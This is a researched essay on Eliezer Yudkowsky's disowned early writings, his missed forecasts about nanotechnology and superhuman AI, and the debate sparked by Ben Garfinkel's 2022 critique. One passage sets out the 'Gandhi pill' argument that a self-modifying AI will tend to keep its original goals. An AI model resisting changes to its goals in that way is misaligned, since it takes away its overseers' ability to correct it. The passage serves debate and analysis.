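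Some readers thought he overstated the idea's importance. A commenter called Roko objected that many minds, including Roko's own, don't consistently maximise anything. Another reader replied that one can always invent a utility function to fit an agent's behaviour. In their example, a program that endlessly alternates between two states maximises a function that gives the alternating history a value of 1 and every other history 0. Roko answered that this definition makes every agent a utility maximiser, so the claim is trivial.

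Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not good optimizers, but this doesn't weaken the case against the 1997 design, which requires only that someone could build a powerful mind with an arbitrary goal. His certainty about what that design would have done is harder to justify, because he had no working program and doubted that the design was fully coherent.

### A stricter standard

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002. The LessWrong Wiki's page on the series dates the final change to 2003, and one reader who remembered the period thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said. If late 2002 is right, it would explain why he used 2002 as the cutoff on his Singularity page, and why he was once unsure about 2002 and 2003.

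Yudkowsky refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought that would exaggerate his own importance. He also took no comfort in never having had any code to run, because he had fully intended to write it. He decided he had to stop and say he was not ready, which was embarrassing in a field where people expected researchers to have a program or need only the funding for one.

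His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." In "Creating Friendly AI", he had accepted some remaining risk from a Friendly AI, provided that the risk he could remove by waiting was small compared with the danger of nanotechnological war, biological weapons or someone else's unfriendly AI. He now thought that being safer than the alternatives was not enough, because he was not "being graded on a curve" and the best project in the world could still kill everyone.

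One argument for the older standard is that, if the alternatives really are worse, a project that refuses to take any risk may only make way for a more reckless one. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a version of this argument in the comments. He expected that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness beforehand would probably not finish first. He also doubted that anyone could solve it without a concrete AI design to work on.

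Another commenter replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That answer works if an AI built on a best guess would almost certainly be fatal, as Yudkowsky believed. He compared people who said "I do not know it cannot work" to people who expect to win the lottery. Legg's objection would be much stronger if a guess had a reasonable chance of success. The rule also does nothing to stop competitors who don't adopt it.

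Yudkowsky did not abandon AI. In a message from 9 December 2002, quoted by a commenter, he said he would like to see research into enhancing human intelligence and offered his own ideas, if someone could provide at least $100 million a year. He didn't expect anyone to do so, and computers were getting faster in the meantime.

### What he kept

On his current site, Yudkowsky still presents the intelligence explosion as the central issue, but he now says the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips. He still thinks the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligence that comes from Earth.

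He supports the second claim with a story about Gandhi. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what the pill would do. In the same way, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2001 with his calculation about the three supergoals, but he used it then to show what programmers had to design around, and he now uses it to explain why the first AI's goals matter so much.

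As Roko had also pointed out, the argument doesn't cover minds with confused or conflicting goals. Gandhi knows what he values, but a mind that doesn't might change its goals as it improved itself, and Roko had seen no evidence that such minds would turn into consistent maximisers. Yudkowsky's wording partly allows for this, since he says only that sufficiently advanced minds will "tend to" preserve their motivations.

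In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought technology enthusiasts were mostly right about the harm government regulation would do, but he had become more sympathetic to their opponents and had lost much of his faith that science and private industry would do better.

He kept much of his early picture of the future. In 1997 he thought any self-improving AI would discover the right goals, so he wanted to build one as soon as possible. Once he believed that it could have any goals and would probably keep them, the same picture gave him a reason to wait until he knew how to choose its goals.

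Yudkowsky kept much of his early thinking despite the notices. He writes on his homepage that technology will "very shortly", on a historical scale, break the upper limit on intelligence, and that he works on AI that can rewrite and improve itself. He said much the same about self-improving AI in his early writings, though he disowns his opinions from that period a few paragraphs further down the page.

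## Can critics still hold the old texts against him?

Nobody can fairly quote the early essays as Yudkowsky's present opinion, because he has disowned them on his homepage since at least about 2008. Most critics instead use them as a record of his predictions. He gave dates for nanotechnology, a war fought with it, and superhuman AI, and those dates have all passed. The dispute is over how much people can infer from those misses about his current predictions.

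### The forecasts

The forecast critics quote most is about nanotechnology. In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky listed signs that it was close. Laboratories could already produce any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein, and atomic force probes could position single atoms. He thought 100K of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology "overnight". He believed Eric Drexler's ballpark figure was 2013, and wrote that his own guess "would be no later than 2010".

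Yudkowsky thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain. He expected civilisation to keep changing, perhaps through several rounds of nanotechnological war and recovery, until people either created superintelligence or wiped themselves out. His best guess was that "the issue will be settled now."

Also in 1999, he wrote that the "most realistic estimate" for a seed AI was 2020, and put "nanowar" before 2015. By those estimates, nanowar would come at least five years before the AI that was supposed to prevent it.

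By 2001 he had forecast that his own institute's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity" no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2020, with 2008 or 2010 as the likeliest dates. In the next sentence, he called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 | Wrong |
| 1999 | War with nanotechnology before 2015 | Wrong |
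| 1999 | A seed AI goes far beyond human ability in 2020 | Wrong |
| 2001 | The institute's own AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020 | Wrong; the institute never built one |

The 2001 miss is worse than the words "only a guess" suggest. Yudkowsky later explained that he had arrived at the same range for the Singularity by taking his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moving both dates outward until anything earlier or later seemed unlikely. He had therefore meant the range to be wide enough to include the actual date.

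Lack of funding is a better excuse. Yudkowsky once said he would have a reasonable chance of finishing by 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year, but he never received that much. However, this excuses only the institute, since companies with far larger budgets had not built a superhuman AI by 2020 either.

None of this refutes the idea that AI can help to improve AI, and AI companies now use their own models in their research.

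The year 2021, from "Staring into the Singularity", is harder to judge. In August 2001 a reader named Charles Hixson applied the essay's series to real computers. If speeds were doubling every 18 months in March of that year, and each doubling took half as long as the last, speeds would become infinite after 36 months, in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection" and could start only once AIs matched human researchers. He thought progress would then take a couple of weeks, not years, because the AIs would also improve their software and absorb more hardware. So the series was not his forecast, and he expected something more extreme. He didn't address the 2021 figure in his reply, but that was a date for computers matching the brain, not for the Singularity.

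### Garfinkel's case

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel posted on the EA Forum in June 2022, makes the most detailed case for taking the old forecasts into account. By then Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk for this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probability estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

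Garfinkel's first two examples were the nanotechnology forecast and the institute's plan to build its own AI. He added some of the technical work to the second. In 2001 the institute was developing Flare, a programming language for writing seed AI, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". By 2005 Yudkowsky was telling would-be programmers that he had a deeper theory than the one in "Levels of Organization", and that a few brilliant people might be enough to build the AI. The 2005 example shows that some of the optimism in the disowned texts was still there three years after the last cut-off in the notices.

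Garfinkel admitted that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty. He gave four reasons for doing it anyway:

- The old belief closely resembles the current one, since in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon bring disaster.
- He had thought about it a great deal and was active among people who discussed such questions.
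- It isn't clear when he stopped believing it.
- Twenty is not all that young, and people's style of thinking in their early twenties tends to persist.

Yudkowsky's 1999 belief only partly resembles his present one. In 1999 he believed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and that people would almost certainly misuse it. The technology didn't arrive, so the first prediction failed and nobody has been able to test the second. His present certainty, like that second prediction, is mostly about a technology's consequences, in this case what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence. The failed date is therefore a good reason to distrust his dates, but a weaker reason to distrust his view of what a superintelligence would do.

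Garfinkel also argued that the disavowals don't address the relevant error. As he remembered them, Yudkowsky's writings about his early mistakes explain why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI but don't discuss why he had been so confident about technological forecasts. This fairly describes the 2008 posts, where Yudkowsky mentions the race against nanotechnology but doesn't ask why he had been so sure there was one.

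The other examples were more recent. In one, a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that could reprogram itself, without needing much computing power. Garfinkel thought the following decade counted against this, because progress had taken huge amounts of computing power and data. No notice covers that debate, so a critic who wants to show that Yudkowsky is overconfident doesn't need the old texts. But Garfinkel said in the comments that old forecasts have the advantage of being less ambiguous, since there has been time to see whether they came true.

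He attached many caveats. He called his examples "cherry-picked", said a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He had not read "Coding a Transhuman AI" or properly read "Levels of Organization". His impression that they had aged badly came partly from not knowing of any promising later work that built on them.

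After the discussion, he also conceded that he had not shown how to weigh the misses against Yudkowsky's long experience, which left his own main conclusion under-supported. He regretted not explaining where the examples came from. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come away thinking that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. The examples were the first that came to mind. When he realised that he could not show they were representative, he labelled them cherry-picked instead of doing a full count. He said he might drop one of the later examples, but he stood by the one about nanotechnology.

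### The replies

The longest objection came from Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong. He thought that criticising the 1999 forecast made about as much sense as digging up someone's high-school essays. He listed some of his own high-school beliefs, including that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He argued that people could hold Yudkowsky's early opinions against him only because he had been honest enough to write them down.

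Garfinkel answered that few teenagers decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years working on the problem. The comparison with school essays looks weak, because Yudkowsky built "The Plan to Singularity" around outracing nanotechnology and co-founded the institute seven months after publishing it.

Habryka was more persuasive about the 2001 forecast. He pointed to the words "only a guess" and said the range read more like a 70% interval than a 90% one, which would mean Yudkowsky expected the outcome to fall outside it about three times in ten.

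The confidence level Yudkowsky intended for his range makes a large difference. Suppose an overconfident forecaster's ranges miss half the time. If Yudkowsky meant his range as a 90% interval, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss only one time in ten, so the overconfident one is five times as likely to miss. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky equally likely to be either kind of forecaster should, after the miss, be about 83% sure that he was overconfident. If he meant it as a 70% interval, the ratio is only 5 to 3, and the figure is about 63%. The miss rate of one half is invented, but the comparison shows why the two sides could read the same sentence so differently. Yudkowsky's account of how he had widened the dates suggests something closer to 90%.

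The three 1999 forecasts all depended on the same belief about how fast technology was advancing, so it is fairer to count them as roughly one additional mistake, rather than three independent ones.

It was also a common mistake. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010, and in 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. This makes it harder to argue that Yudkowsky was unusually bad at forecasting. But Garfinkel argued only that Yudkowsky deserved no special deference, and making the same mistake as others is enough to support that.

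Habryka also complained about selection. He was confident he could write an even more damaging post about any other central figure in the effective altruism movement. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, added that this kind of scoring favours people who say little. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and suggested that readers correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give a lot of weight to his general outlook.

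Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed with Ngo about how much the exact probability matters. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity makes a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000 if the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, but in more than half of cases if that chance is below 50%. People deciding where to spend money therefore need to know whether to believe the number, even if they already take the argument seriously.

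Habryka also quoted the notice on Yudkowsky's homepage and said that Yudkowsky had disowned his pre-2002 views dozens of times. Another commenter replied that this was irrelevant, because Garfinkel had not attributed the old views to the present-day Yudkowsky and disowning an opinion does not remove a bad prediction from anyone's record. Someone answered that people would trust Yudkowsky less if he blamed bad luck and still defended the reasoning, so they should trust him more if he has visibly learned from the mistake.

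Both points are sound. The record stays the same whatever Yudkowsky says about it now, but what he learned affects how well it predicts his future mistakes. He gives almost no reasons in the notices, so they are little help in judging what he learned. Garfinkel said he had looked for, but not found, a post in which Yudkowsky admitted having spent years motivated by a mistaken fear of nanotechnology and explained what he had learned from it.

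### "A certain teenaged futurist"

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long imaginary dialogue about AI forecasting. In it, a version of Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who once made his own predictions about AI. Yudkowsky's character would rather not discuss it, but admits that "I can see how someone might think it was relevant". The character then quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, including its dates of 2020 for seed AI and 2015 for nanowar.

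He was reluctant because he disliked people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better, and he didn't want to use his own youth as evidence against other forecasters.

The dialogue also contains a defence of the young man. A character named Humbali complains that he hadn't even put a probability distribution on his predictions. Yudkowsky's character answers that almost nobody did so in 1999, and that the young man had not yet read *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a book on cognitive biases that Emil Gilliam later sent him. He also gives the young man some credit for being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", rather than avoiding embarrassment by giving very wide ranges around the same badly reasoned dates.

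The passage answers part of Garfinkel's charge. Yudkowsky had publicly acknowledged the failed forecasts, including the one about a nanotechnological war, six months before Garfinkel wrote that he never seemed to have taken them into account. One defender read the passage as a straightforward admission that Yudkowsky had been really wrong and would not make the same mistakes today.

That reading is generous, because Yudkowsky blames the habits of the time and his ignorance of cognitive biases but doesn't say why he was so sure that disaster was near or whether the same tendency might affect his views on AI. The appeal to the habits of the time is also weaker than it looks. As another commenter pointed out, Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and prediction markets in 1996. Hanson was a prominent Extropian, so these ideas were circulating among the people Yudkowsky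 was writing for.

He did change one habit. In a remark quoted in the same thread, he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and said he avoided turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities. He may well have learned this from 1999, but it also makes his newer views on timing harder to check.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and reviewers took a new interest in his past. *The Guardian*'s reviewer wrote on 22 September that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

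This is not quite what he wrote. In the passage that Garfinkel quotes, 2010 is the latest date for nanotechnology to arrive. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to be catastrophic, but he gave no year for human extinction and thought superintelligence might prevent it. Garfinkel's own summary more carefully attaches the date to the technology and calls extinction the default result. The *Guardian* reviewer did not mention there that Yudkowsky had disowned his writing from that period, but put little weight on the forecast, conceding in the next lines that someone can be overconfident, "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

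Two other accounts of his career from around the book's publication describe a change of mind without giving dates. In Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky sets out to build superhuman AI, soon realises how dangerous it could be, and turns to safety research. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile profile for the *New Statesman*, describes three stages: excitement, then the hope of aligning AI, then the belief that nobody can. Watkins mentions neither the failed forecasts nor the notices. He also wrongly places "Coding a Transhuman AI" after the founding of LessWrong, which would date it to 2009 or later. Yudkowsky announced it in 1998. Anyone who relied on Watkins would think the text was too recent for the notices to cover.

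The old forecasts also appear in online lists of failed predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes two of Yudkowsky's among entries for Moravec, Vinge and many others. One presents the speed-doubling series from "Staring into the Singularity" as a prediction for 2021, although he had called it a metaphor in 2001. The other, on a page titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, covers the institute's forecast. The page cites Garfinkel's post as its source, but its quotation doesn't match the post's wording. It also gives 2010 as the predicted year, although the range ran to 2020. The forecast was wrong in either case.

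According to that page, Yudkowsky has publicly called "this class of prediction" an error, but the page does not mention the notices or where he made this statement. Garfinkel had looked for such a statement and not found one.

People also still link to Garfinkel's post. A post on the blog *Reflective Altruism* linked to it in December 2025, and an EA Forum commenter did in January 2026.

Other readers still recommend the essays, as George Hotz did with "Staring into the Singularity" in 2023. The listing of his recommendation links to an Internet Archive copy, so people who follow the link bypass the homepage where Yudkowsky disowns the essay.
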